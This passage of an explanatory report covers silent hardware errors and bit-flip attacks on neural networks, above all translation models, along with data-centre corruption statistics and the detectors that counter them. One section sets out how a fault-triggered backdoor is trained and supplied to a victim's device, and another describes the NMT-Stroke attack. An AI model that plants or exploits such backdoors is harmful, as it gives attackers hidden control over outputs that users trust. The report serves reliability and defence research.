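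The researchers first searched for a place on the chip where pulses often caused wrong results without stopping the device. They then ran 256 trials there for each classifier at each of two timings, with one pulse and 512 pictures per trial. The pulse came either one second after the classifier started work or one second before, when the model was loaded but idle. In the table, a small change means that accuracy changed by 1 to 50 percentage points, and a collapse means that it fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until the researchers reloaded the model.

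| Network | Pulse | No clear change | Small change | Collapse until reload | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | while working | 57.0% | 0.4% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | while working | 47.7% | 2.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| VGG-11 | while working | 25.0% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-18 | while idle | 68.4% | 0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50 | while idle | 53.9% | 0% | 26.6% | 19.5% |
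| VGG-11 | while idle | 35.5% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 11.7% |

After a collapse, accuracy was below 5%, but the device kept returning answers without reporting an error. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time. Pulses also caused collapses when the device was idle, so checking the model only when it is loaded would not be enough.

Some of the wrong results resemble those of translation models with a flipped weight. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 cases, the network gave the same answer for every picture, much as a translation model with a damaged encoder can return the same text for every sentence. In the other ten, the answers varied, and about 23% matched those of the undamaged network. The researchers could not tell whether the pulse had damaged the weights, the program's instructions or the device's settings.

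The collapse rates of 18% to 31% were measured at a position chosen because faults were frequent there. When the researchers aimed pulses at 2,750 random positions with the device idle, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested only one stick and didn't run an equally long series without pulses, though ordinary accuracy measurements on each day of the experiment showed no significant drift. The percentages therefore describe how this stick responded to pulses and can't be used to predict how often such a device would fail in ordinary use.

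### A trigger inside the network

Hommes and colleagues used faults more precisely, to activate a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger is usually a pattern in the input, but in their attack a physical fault creates the trigger inside the network, so the input image contains nothing suspicious.

The attacker first studies which wrong values a fault produces when it hits a particular instruction, then trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever those values appear. The attacker gets this network onto the victim's device, for example through a compromised supplier. The network works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the chosen answer when the attacker causes the fault at the right moment.

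Hommes and colleagues experimented on an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor common in embedded devices, using networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). They targeted the instructions that copy data and those that multiply and add numbers in a layer. Both electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches produced faults precise enough to trigger a backdoor. The attack evaded representative detection methods, which normally search for a trigger in the input. The researchers could adapt these methods to detect the attack, but only by making strong assumptions about the kind of fault.

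This attack lets an attacker control the model's answer, which few physical attacks on neural networks have done, but it requires both a tampered model and access to the device. NMT-Stroke starts from an untampered translation model but needs dozens of bit flips in its memory. In principle, someone could train a translator to produce a particular sentence after a fault, but these experiments tested only classifiers that choose among ten answers.

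### Servers, phones and earpieces

These experiments provide little evidence about the translations that a data centre produces. The 17 earlier attacks in the overview by Hommes and colleagues were on microcontrollers, reprogrammable chips and the Neural Compute Stick, not on server GPUs. Large translation models have far more weights than the networks in these experiments, and the servers that run them commonly have ECC. An attacker would also need physical access to the server. Kučerák and colleagues had to remove the casing of the Neural Compute Stick, and most of the pulses that caused silent errors came from a coil within about half a millimetre of the chip.

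A phone or earpiece that translates offline is a closer match to these experiments. It needs a small model, probably with 8-bit integer weights like those on the Coral accelerator, and its owner may leave it with a repairer or lose sight of it while travelling. A fault that lasts until the model is reloaded could affect a whole conversation, and the user may not know the other language well enough to notice.

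The ratio of crashes to silent errors could still be different on a phone. Coelho and colleagues attribute the Coral's low crash rate partly to its separation from the computer that controls it. Phones often have the accelerator and the main processor on the same chip, so a neutron could hit either one.

For radiation, the number of devices matters more than where they are. If a phone had the failure rate in the worked example, its owner would almost certainly never see a wrong translation caused by a neutron. A company with 100,000 processors at that rate would have a silent error about every 39 days and would not know which customer had received the result.

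## Hardware errors recorded in working data centres

In large data centres, defective chips seem to cause many more silent errors than neutrons do. Meta (2025) estimates that silent data corruption occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million in the past for bit flips from soft errors. The company doesn't say how many devices the estimate covers or over what period, so it is only a rough guide. Meta first described the problem in 2021, in ordinary processors (CPUs).

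### A processor that got powers of 1.1 wrong

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook that began with missing files. A program calculated the size of each compressed file before unpacking it, and skipped the file if the size was zero. Occasionally it calculated a size of zero for a file that wasn't empty, so the file never reached the database.

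Engineers traced the losses to one server, whose logs contained no sign of a fault. The errors were intermittent when the program ran several threads at once. When the engineers ran it as a single thread, they found that core 59 of the processor always failed on certain numbers and always succeeded on others. The table shows the whole-number part of some of the results.

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on the defective processor |
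|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

The zeros eventually attracted attention because files disappeared. The last result is only 22% too high, which is much easier to miss. The engineers cut 430,000 lines of machine instructions to 60 that still reproduced the fault, then used those 60 lines to find other affected machines.

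Facebook ran a large collection of such tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty CPUs, or very roughly one per thousand machines. Nobody knows how many wrong results these CPUs had produced in service before they failed a test.

These processors had passed the manufacturers' tests, but Dixit and colleagues explain that some defects show up only after weeks or months of use. In Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, Dixit also says that data centres once tested each CPU for only a few hours before putting it into service.

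Google engineers reported the same problem in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which calls the unreliable processor cores "mercurial" and appeals to chip designers, manufacturers and software architects to work on the problem together. *SiliFuzz* (2021), also from Google, describes one way to find such cores. A program tries varied test inputs on software simulations of a CPU and keeps those that exercise many parts of the simulation. It then runs these tests on many machines and looks for cores whose results differ from the others'.

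*SiliFuzz* also distinguishes a logic bug, which is a design mistake in every chip of the same version, from an electrical defect, which affects only one or a few chips. Core 59 had an electrical defect, since other processors computed the powers of 1.1 correctly.

### How a defective chip differs from a particle strike

A defect can affect some inputs and not others because signals take different paths through a circuit for different numbers. Dixit and colleagues mention mistimed signals, which can flip a bit, as one possible cause. If one path is slow, calculations that don't use it still come out right. Voltage, clock frequency and temperature also matter, according to Meta, so the same chip can pass a test when cool and fail it when hot.

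After a particle strike, repeating the calculation will almost certainly give the correct result, unless the strike changed a stored weight, in which case reloading the model will repair it. Neither remedy is reliable against a defective circuit, because the same chip can produce the same wrong number again, and reloading the model doesn't change the circuit it runs on.

Errors caused by neutrons are spread over all the machines in a data centre, while errors caused by defects are concentrated in a few. Suppose a translation service has 10,000 accelerators, ten of them defective, and assigns each request to an accelerator at random. On average, one request in a thousand reaches a defective chip, and most of those may still be translated correctly. A user who notices a strange result and tries again will probably reach a healthy chip. But the owner of a single server with a defective chip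 could get the same wrong translation of a sentence every time.

An average failure rate doesn't show how unevenly defects spread errors across cards. In the neutron example, the operator could reasonably expect one misclassified picture every 13 months from any group of 10,000 cards. With defects, most groups of a hundred cards would have no errors, but a group with a bad card might have thousands.

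### Interruptions in large training runs

The best-known counts of silent errors in AI hardware come from training, because it uses thousands of accelerators at once for weeks. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Lockwood reports in notes on the reliability of large computing systems that the training stopped 466 times over 54 days, and that 419 of these stops were unplanned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned stops, the GPUs' main memory caused 72 and software bugs caused 54. Meta attributed six of the unplanned stops, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption.

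The run used about 21 million GPU-hours, so one such interruption occurred per 3.5 million GPU-hours on average, or one every nine days. This rate, about 290 per billion GPU-hours, is roughly 27 times the neutron failure rate in the worked example. The comparison is loose because the H100 is a much larger chip than the RTX A2000 and the beam test counted wrong labels instead of interruptions.

The six cases cannot include corruption that nobody noticed, and some corruption is easy to miss. Meta describes two common patterns. In the first, an error produces a "not a number" value, which spreads from one accelerator to the rest and can halt the whole cluster. In the second, which is less conspicuous, an error changes the gradients used to adjust the weights, but the gradients stay within a normal range. The other accelerators use the wrong gradients, and training seems to continue normally.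 The effects can take weeks or months to appear.

Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. The number is close to Meta's, but it is per training run, not per chip. Lockwood notes in *Silent data corruption* that Google doesn't say exactly how it detected the errors, or whether it caught only those in the high-order bits. The two companies may therefore have been counting different things.

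A defective accelerator in a translation service damages only the translations it processes, but one that distorts the weights during training affects every copy of the finished model, even copies running on fault-free hardware.

### Training on 15 machines known to be faulty

The strongest evidence about real defects comes from machines that a cloud provider had kept out of service. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), from Harvard and Amazon, studied 15 of them in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. All 15 had failed tests because of silent errors. Some had been healthy at first and failed only after customers had trained models on them.

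The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained identical language models on both, executing every instruction in the same order. Healthy machines always produced identical results, so any difference had to be a hardware error. In the first experiment, they compared the two machines' numbers after every attention and feed-forward step and replaced the wrong ones to keep errors from building up.

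Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this experiment, and another three made errors only in the backward pass, which calculates gradients and takes place only in training. The other nine also made errors in the forward pass, the same kind of calculation that a translation model performs in service. The table shows four of these nine. The last column applies each machine's error rate to the attention steps of the original Transformer, which produce about 184,000 numbers when translating a 20-token sentence into one of equal length.

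| Machine | Share of attention outputs that were wrong | Wrong numbers in translation, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Node 14 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | one in about 84,000 sentences |
| Node 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | one in about 3,200 sentences |
| Node 7 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | two in about five sentences |
| Node 11 | 2.9 × 10⁻² | about 5,300 in every sentence |

Node 7 is the median of the nine. The estimates average over bursts of errors and the long error-free periods between them. A small translation model might also strain the chips less than training does. Still, machines that would each count as "one faulty device" in Meta's statistics differ in their error rates by a factor of more than 400 million.

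In Node 9's worst step, the wrong attention outputs were off by an average of 119 times the correct value. Other errors were small enough to resemble ordinary rounding. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* similarly distinguishes corruption that behaves like harmless numerical noise from corruption that makes training diverge.

#### Normal training curves and different weights

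In a second experiment, Ma, Pei and colleagues let the errors accumulate. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones. Node 13 made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. The loss looked the same on all the machines, so monitoring it alone would have given no reason to suspect a defect.

Models with different weights can perform equally well. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty machines scored about as well as the one from a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than answers did when the researchers reordered the training examples on healthy hardware.

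The exception was the model trained on Node 6, which got every answer wrong on CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right. The loss on Node 6 had jumped shortly before the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Similar jumps occurred earlier on other machines, and the finished models were fine. Node 6 had one of the lower error rates in the first experiment, so the frequency of errors did not reliably predict the damage.

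The size of an error may also be a poor guide to the harm it does. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), which proposes a way to protect training, some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage.

These results show what defective machines can do, but not how common they are. The 15 machines were chosen because they had failed tests, and each trained a whole model by itself. In a large run, one faulty machine would do only a small part of the calculation.

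### Errors that GPUs record

Studies of GPUs in service usually rely on error logs, which contain only errors that the hardware or its driver detected. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) examines such logs for memory errors over 67.77 million GPU-hours on 10,693 A100 GPUs in three American supercomputers (Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter).

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) give more detailed figures for Delta, at the University of Illinois, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They examined 855 days of logs from 206 nodes (servers with four or eight GPUs each), which had 848 A40 and A100 cards in all. They counted 63,253 errors after merging identical messages that followed one another within five seconds. The table lists the most frequent types, along with double bit flips.

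| Error | Number | Average node-hours between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 38,905 | 109 |
| Memory management error | 18,876 | 224 |
| Error in the link between GPUs | 2,987 | 1,415 |
| Failure of the GPU's control processor | 2,136 | 1,979 |
| Two flipped bits in one word of memory | 32 | 132,098 |

A single defective GPU caused 99% of the errors in the first row, or about 61% of all errors on the 206 nodes. An average error rate for Delta's GPUs would therefore mostly reflect that GPU. In one case, an uncontained error continued for 17 days and produced over a million log messages.

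It also affects the study's best-known conclusion, that GPU memory is more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU's hardware. Cui and colleagues left the uncontained memory errors out of that comparison because so few cards produced them. Memory is about seven times less reliable than the other hardware if all of those errors are counted, and about ten times more reliable if only the worst card's errors are left out.

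Some entries in the log are not hardware faults, because memory management errors can also result from driver bugs or from a program trying to access an invalid address.

The 32 double bit flips occurred over about 17 million GPU-hours, or one per 540,000 GPU-hours. ECC corrects single flips, and Delta's logs don't include them. An error that ECC didn't detect, like the triple flip in the GPUThor experiment, wouldn't appear as an uncorrected error.

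Most of the recorded errors would interrupt a translation service instead of making it mistranslate. For example, when the GPU's power management unit stopped communicating properly, 97% of the affected jobs failed. About a third of the jobs that encountered a GPU link error still finished successfully, because the links detect damaged messages and send them again. On average, a GPU node on Delta was unavailable for about seven minutes a day.

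A revised version of the study by Cui and colleagues covers 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over 11.7 million GPU-hours. The average time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on an H100 than on an A100. The researchers consider the H100's recovery mechanisms inadequate for its larger memory. These are detected errors, so they give little indication of how often an H100 returns a wrong result without reporting it.

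### Why nobody knows the number of silent errors

Silent errors leave no entry in a log, so engineers have to find them by other means before they can count them. They can test a chip with calculations whose answers they know, but a faulty chip may fail only with certain numbers and under certain conditions. Core 59, for example, would have passed a test that used 1.1⁵². There are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

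Faults can also go undetected between tests. One of Meta's testing systems checks each machine every 45 to 60 days, usually during maintenance, so a chip that goes bad the day after its check could produce wrong results for up to two months. A faster Meta system runs short tests alongside normal work and covers all the company's machines within days, but a short test is less likely to detect a rare fault.

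Ma, Pei and colleagues compared Node 14's results with those of a healthy machine during training. When they compared results after every step inside the model, they found errors only very rarely over 4,000 rounds. When they compared only once per round, the results differed every time. They attributed this to the frequent comparisons keeping the accelerators waiting, which left the chips less busy and so less prone to errors.

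Someone who notices a wrong result still has to trace it to the hardware. At Facebook, this took several engineering teams, even though the missing files were obvious. Meta says that similar investigations of AI systems can involve hundreds of engineers. A user who gets one bad translation has much less evidence of a hardware fault, because translation models also make mistakes on fault-free hardware. If anyone records the error, they will usually count it as an ordinary mistranslation.

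Counts of faulty chips leave out chips that no test has caught, and counts of silent errors leave out errors that nobody traced to a chip. Logs of detected errors can overcount faults, since one persistent fault can produce thousands of entries. None of these figures can be converted into a number of wrong translations per million sentences.

### Thai characters in English answers

Meta warns that silent errors can affect the output of language models and reach thousands of users, but its account gives no example of a wrong answer or translation traced to a particular chip. In the best-documented case of strange output from a commercial chatbot, users of Anthropic's Claude complained in August and early September 2025 that its answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problems to three errors in software and configuration rather than to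 hardware faults.

A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU accelerators caused one incident that looked very much like a hardware fault. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors. In fault-injection experiments, bit flips have also made language models mix English with Chinese.

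A bug in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip, was harder to find. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. On TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Its results could also depend on which calculations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, an engineer who knew about core 59 or Node 14 might reasonably have suspected a defective chip.

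The third error sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. By comparison, if one accelerator in a thousand is defective and requests are spread evenly, about 0.1% of requests reach a defective chip. A mistake in software or configuration can affect every server that receives it, so it can easily do more damage than defective hardware.

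Where the errors occurred was a better clue to their cause than the text. The Thai characters and the compiler bug affected only Anthropic's own service, not the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offered. The compiler bug also disappeared when engineers ran the same code on CPUs. With a defective chip, the errors would occur on only one machine, and an identical machine with the same software and input would give the right answer. To make that comparison, an operator has to know which machine produced a translation and be able to repeat the calculation exactly.

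## Why wrong outputs pass ordinary checks, and how well detectors work

An operator compares two machines only when there is reason to suspect a fault. The usual checks at translation services often miss faults because each covers only one moment or one part of the process. Researchers have built detectors to fill these gaps, and several catch most random faults in experiments. Only one of the groups discussed here tested its detector on a translation model.

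### What ordinary checks miss

Software that downloads a model can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compare it with the one the publisher gives. This reveals a damaged or altered download, but not a bit that later flips in memory, which is the gap NMT-Stroke exploits. The operator could also hash the weights in memory from time to time, but the program would have to read all of them each time, and the hash would still miss faults in calculations.

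ECC protects stored data but not calculations, and attackers have bypassed it with Rowhammer. Ordinary memory faults can exceed its limits too. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites field research on DDR4 memory in which multi-bit faults were becoming more common. The usual error-correcting code can't handle a substantial share of these faults.

Monitoring for crashes catches a fault only if the hardware or software detects something invalid. If a bit flip changes 0.5 to 32,768, which is a valid float16 value, the program keeps running and picks tokens as usual. A monitor that checks for infinities and "not a number" values would also miss this flip, unless a later sum overflowed.

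Rare errors are easy to miss in an average BLEU score. If a fault spoils one translation in 10,000, a test set of 3,000 sentences has only a 26% chance of containing a spoiled one. Even if that sentence lost all its matching words, a score of 25.69 would fall by only about 0.01. A test run before the service starts also can't detect a fault that develops later.

A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge whether a translation is fluent but not whether it is accurate. Such a reader would reject a row of repeated words, but a translation can read well even if it has "messages" in place of "permissions", lacks its last clause, or is the fixed sentence from NMT-Stroke. Most people use a translator because they can't read the original, so they usually can't spot these errors.

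Running the translation again can reveal some faults. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so two runs can differ even on healthy hardware, and a difference is weak evidence of a fault. If the system picks tokens deterministically, a second run will normally expose a transient computation fault but repeat an error caused by a corrupted weight. Matching outputs from one machine are therefore not evidence that its weights are correct.

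### A checksum worked by hand

Most of a translation model's work is matrix multiplication, and a checksum test can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a model multiplies a matrix A, with one row for each of two tokens, by a weight matrix W:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

AW = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The column sums of AW are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The program can get the same two numbers another way. It first adds up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6], and then multiplies this single row by W:

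4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a computation fault changes one entry of AW, the two results no longer agree. But if a weight was already wrong before the multiplication, both calculations use it, so their results still agree.

| Fault | Column sums of AW | Column sums of A, multiplied by W | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [62, 72] | [62, 72] | passes |
| The result 43 becomes 59 | [78, 72] | [62, 72] | alarm |
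| The weight 5 becomes 13 before the multiplication | [94, 72] | [94, 72] | passes |

To catch the wrong weight, the program needs row sums of W that it stored before the flip. These are 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. Multiplying A by these two numbers gives 41 and 93, which should equal the row sums of AW. With the wrong weight, AW becomes [[27, 22], [67, 50]], and its row sums are 49 and 117, so the test raises an alarm. If the program computed the row sums of W after the flip, it would get 19 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 49 and 117, which match the row sums of the wrong AW, so the test would miss the error.

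Stored sums also reduce the computation needed for the test when a model generates one token at a time. Matrix A then has only one row, so its column sums are that row, and the first version of the test repeats the entire multiplication. The version with stored sums multiplies the row by one column instead of a whole matrix.

Both versions miss some errors. Two errors that cancel out in a sum go undetected. Floating-point rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the program has to tolerate small differences, and it misses small errors as a result. The test also covers only the multiplication itself. If an earlier fault in a normalisation step corrupted A, the test still passes as long as the multiplication is correct.

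### Seven protections compared

Huang and colleagues propose checksums for selected matrices and, separately, computing the first output token twice. Ma and colleagues use stored weight sums and suppress suspicious results. Theirs is the only one of these methods tested on translation. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds checksum circuits to a chip design. Tahmasivand and colleagues regularly run a fixed test input through the model. *BitFlipScope* describes how to find the damaged part of a model that already performs badly, and *DeepNcode* proposes storing weights in an error-detecting code.

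| Method | Faults it addresses | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective checksums (Huang and colleagues) | soft errors in matrix products | prevented 80.04–90.31% of the accuracy loss | checks on about 31% of the matrix work, estimated from operation counts |
| First token computed twice (Huang and colleagues) | computation faults up to the first token | detected 82.20% of harmful faults | 3.37% longer wait for the first token |
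| Stored weight sums (Ma and colleagues) | random faults in weights and results | BLEU of 50.77 instead of 0 at the highest error rate | under 3% more operations, projected |
| ReaLM (Xie and colleagues) | computation faults at low voltage | cut a rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 | 1.42% more chip area and 1.79% more power, simulated |
| LM-Fix (Tahmasivand and colleagues) | flipped weights | detected 91.1–99.8% of single flips | 1.0–7.7% more time |
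| *BitFlipScope* | flipped weights in one or two blocks | found the right block in all eight single-fault tests without a clean copy | 64 to 256 passes through the model |
| *DeepNcode* | chosen flips in 4-bit and 8-bit weights | 100% detection, argued but not measured | 50–125% more memory for weights |

The percentages are not comparable, since some count detected faults and others measure how much accuracy the protection saved.

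The table has no column for false alarms because only *BitFlipScope* gives a rate. In repeated runs on an undamaged Llama model with 3 billion weights, its method never flagged a block. Even a very low false-alarm rate would matter in a large service. In the neutron example, 10,000 graphics cards had about one harmful error every 13 months. If a service with those cards ran a million checks a day and one in a million gave a false alarm, it would get about 400 false alarms for each harmful error. An experiment would need millions of runs on healthy hardware to rule out such a rate.

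### Which multiplications to check

Huang and colleagues check only the attention output and down-projection weight matrices in each block. They tested this method on four tasks with three models. It prevented the smallest share of the accuracy loss for Gemma on programming problems and the largest for Phi on maths problems.

The 31% estimate reflects these two matrices' share of the arithmetic in the models' matrix multiplications, which ranges from 30.56% to 32.14%. Checking them should therefore take roughly a third as much computation as checking everything. The estimate does not describe how much slower the model runs, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. They point out that checksums require additional memory accesses, which already limit the speed of language models, and the estimate leaves these out because it counts only arithmetic. Their formula also sums the activations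 rather than the weights, so it does not detect a corrupted weight.

Xie and colleagues found the same two parts to be the most sensitive in Llama 2 and in an older model, OPT. Huang and colleagues, who had compared parts only in the last block, suggested that narrowing a vector concentrates an error. Xie and colleagues injected errors in every block and suggested instead that the normalisation after each of the two parts turns a single huge number into an error across the whole vector. This explanation seems better, because the attention output matrix is also sensitive but doesn't narrow the vector.

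ReaLM is meant to save energy by running a chip at a lower voltage, but this slows the chip's signals and makes some results wrong. An ordinary checksum test would make the chip recompute after every error, which would use up much of the energy saved. In ReaLM, the chip estimates the size of the errors from the differences between the checksums, ignores the small ones and recomputes only when there are too many large ones.

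In a simulated chip, the best voltage for the key calculation in OPT was 0.72 volts, down from the normal 0.9. For this calculation, the method used 23% less energy than earlier protection methods. For the attention output and the last feed-forward matrix, it used only 2.4% to 3.4% less, because even a few large errors in these parts do serious damage.

Xie and colleagues chose thresholds that let perplexity rise by up to 0.3 or accuracy fall by up to 0.5%. A translation model could stay within these limits and still occasionally get a word badly wrong. Their method also doesn't cover token-by-token generation for a single user, because chips usually do this work in separate circuits. On a phone that translates for one person, most of the decoder's work would be unprotected.

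### Computing the first token twice

Huang and colleagues' other method computes the first output token twice. After the model has processed the prompt and produced the token, the program feeds in the last prompt token again and reuses the KV cache to recompute it. If the two output tokens differ, the program discards the run and starts again. The check adds only one single-token step, so the delay is small.

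Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache while the model was processing the prompt. Both calculations then used the same wrong keys and values and sometimes produced the same wrong token. A corrupted weight would go undetected for the same reason, and the 82.20% refers only to computation faults.

This check suits multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the whole answer. In a translation, it covers only the first word or part of a word. It misses a fault that occurs at the tenth word, and it may miss one that occurs while the model processes the prompt, because such a fault can leave the first word right and change a later one. Computing every token twice would catch faults that occur at later words, but it would roughly double the time needed to generate the output.

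Huang and colleagues also suggest reducing the damage without detecting faults, by adding worked examples to the prompt or by running the down-projection with 8-bit integers. With ten worked examples instead of none, Phi's score on science questions under computation faults rose from 78.46% to 81.76%.

| Phi's accuracy | Science questions, no fault | Science questions, fault | Yes/no questions, no fault | Yes/no questions, fault |
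|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| Down-projection in 8-bit integers | 84.39% | 83.01% | 82.93% | 81.74% |

8-bit integers help in runs with a fault but lower accuracy by about a point in all the others. By these figures, using them improves average accuracy only if at least 31% to 39% of runs contain a fault at the first token. Faults are far rarer than that on ordinary servers, so the method makes sense only if 8-bit integers have another benefit, such as speed.

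### The test on a translator

Ma and colleagues tested their method on Marian, the English-to-French model that scored 52.71 BLEU without faults. Before running the model, they calculated the sums of each layer's weights and recorded the normal range of each layer's results on part of the training data. While the model runs, the program does a checksum test after each protected layer, comparing two sums. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it sets any results outside the normal range to zero.

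With this protection, Marian's translations hardly suffered, scoring 52.42 at an error rate of 10⁻⁴ and 50.77 at 10⁻³. The unprotected model had collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the rates are per weight, a model with 77 million weights would have 77,000 wrong ones at 10⁻³, about 2,400 of them with a flipped top exponent bit.

Setting out-of-range numbers to zero was essential. When the program instead moved each one to the nearest limit of the range, the score had fallen to 2.74 once the error rate passed 10⁻⁵. Ma and colleagues explain that the model uses a wrong weight repeatedly, so many results end up at the limits. These are still large wrong numbers, whereas a zero adds nothing to later sums.

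The best place for a check depends on the kind of fault. For computation faults in an image classifier, protecting only the value calculation in attention cut the share of wrong answers from 90.4% to 23.2%. For weight faults in the translator, the feed-forward layers were the most vulnerable because they have the largest matrices and so the most flipped bits. Query and key weights needed the least protection, as in other studies of translation models.

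Ma and colleagues say that detection covered 100% of the degradation caused by errors. They give no false-alarm rate. An unusual sentence could occasionally produce a result outside the normal range on healthy hardware, but this would do little harm because the program changes only the results outside that range. The overhead of under 3% is a projection from earlier studies, and nobody has measured it on the translator.

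This method would probably detect NMT-Stroke but not stop it. The attack's flips change the weight sums, so the checksum test should raise an alarm. But NMT-Stroke avoids flips that make weights enormous, so many of the wrong results could fall within the normal range, and the program would not correct them. The operator would have to reload the model after any alarm.

### A fixed test input

LM-Fix runs the same test input through the model after each user request and compares the numbers in the last layer with a stored reference. It releases the response only if they all match. Since most weights affect these numbers, one short test can reveal a bit flip almost anywhere in the model.

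Tahmasivand and colleagues made 500,000 random single flips in each of ten models. The table shows how the length of the test input affected detection and running time in four of them.

| Model and number format | Detected, 1 token | Detected, 200 tokens | Detected, 1,000 tokens | Added time, 200 tokens | Added time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, float32 | 47.6% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
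| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integers | 34.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B, bfloat16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, float16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues summarise their results as detecting "more than 94%" of single bit flips. That figure is the average for 200 tokens, and five of the ten models were below it. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits, where rounding can absorb the change, and they did not noticeably affect perplexity. The detection rate was close to 100% when several bits flipped at once.

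Testing would add proportionally more time to translation. Tahmasivand and colleagues measured an added time of 1% to 7.7% for responses of up to 200 tokens, which they describe as the worst case. A 20-token translation takes roughly a tenth as long to generate, so testing after every sentence could add 10% to 77%. Testing every few minutes would add far less time, but users could receive wrong translations between tests.

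The researchers also say that LM-Fix handles faults in arithmetic, but it can do so only if the faults last. If a particle disturbs one multiplication during a translation, the disturbance is over by the time the test input runs, and the test passes. The test would also miss a bit flip in the KV cache for the user's text, because it builds its own cache. It might detect a defective circuit, but only if it happened to use numbers on which the circuit fails.

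Exact comparison can also fail a healthy model. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order can change if the server processes the test together with a varying number of user requests. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest running the test alongside user requests but report no measurement of false alarms.

After an alarm, the program can repair the model without reloading it. It first clears the processor's cache, in case only the cached copy is wrong. If the test still fails, the program compares each layer with a stored reference, narrows the fault down to particular rows and columns of a matrix, and calculates the original weights from redundant data. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The redundant data take up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, and the repair was more than 100 times as fast as a full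 reload.

### Finding the damaged block and coding the weights

*BitFlipScope* is more useful for locating a fault than for first detecting one. If a clean copy of the model is available, the program gives the clean and faulty copies the same input and finds the first block where their vectors differ. It then uses hashes to find the corrupted matrix within that block and compares the individual weights. Restoring the correct weights fully recovered accuracy in every test.

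Without a clean copy, the program relies on the fact that each block adds its contribution F(h) to the vector h that it receives. It multiplies this contribution by a factor α:

new vector = h + α × F(h)

Setting a block's scaling factor α slightly above or below 1 makes little difference if the block is undamaged. If the block is badly damaged, a larger α makes the model's answers much worse and a smaller α makes them better. The program tries several values of α on each block and flags any block whose effect on the loss is very different from that of the others.

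The researchers tested this on single bit flips in four blocks of each of two Llama models. Leaving out the damaged block's contribution raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip. These faults were easy to find because GenBFA had picked the bits for the damage they do. A flip that makes a translation model drop an occasional "not" would barely change its average loss, so this method would have little signal to detect.

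One bit flip in an ordinary 4-bit weight can turn 0 into −8. To detect such flips, *DeepNcode* stores extra bits, as ECC does. It encodes each 4-bit weight as a 7-bit pattern, and if one or two of those bits flip, the program detects an invalid pattern when it decodes the weights. An 8-bit weight takes up 12 to 14 bits. Decoding before every use added about 37% to the running time of a small image classifier, so the researchers suggest decoding only once every 1,000 uses.

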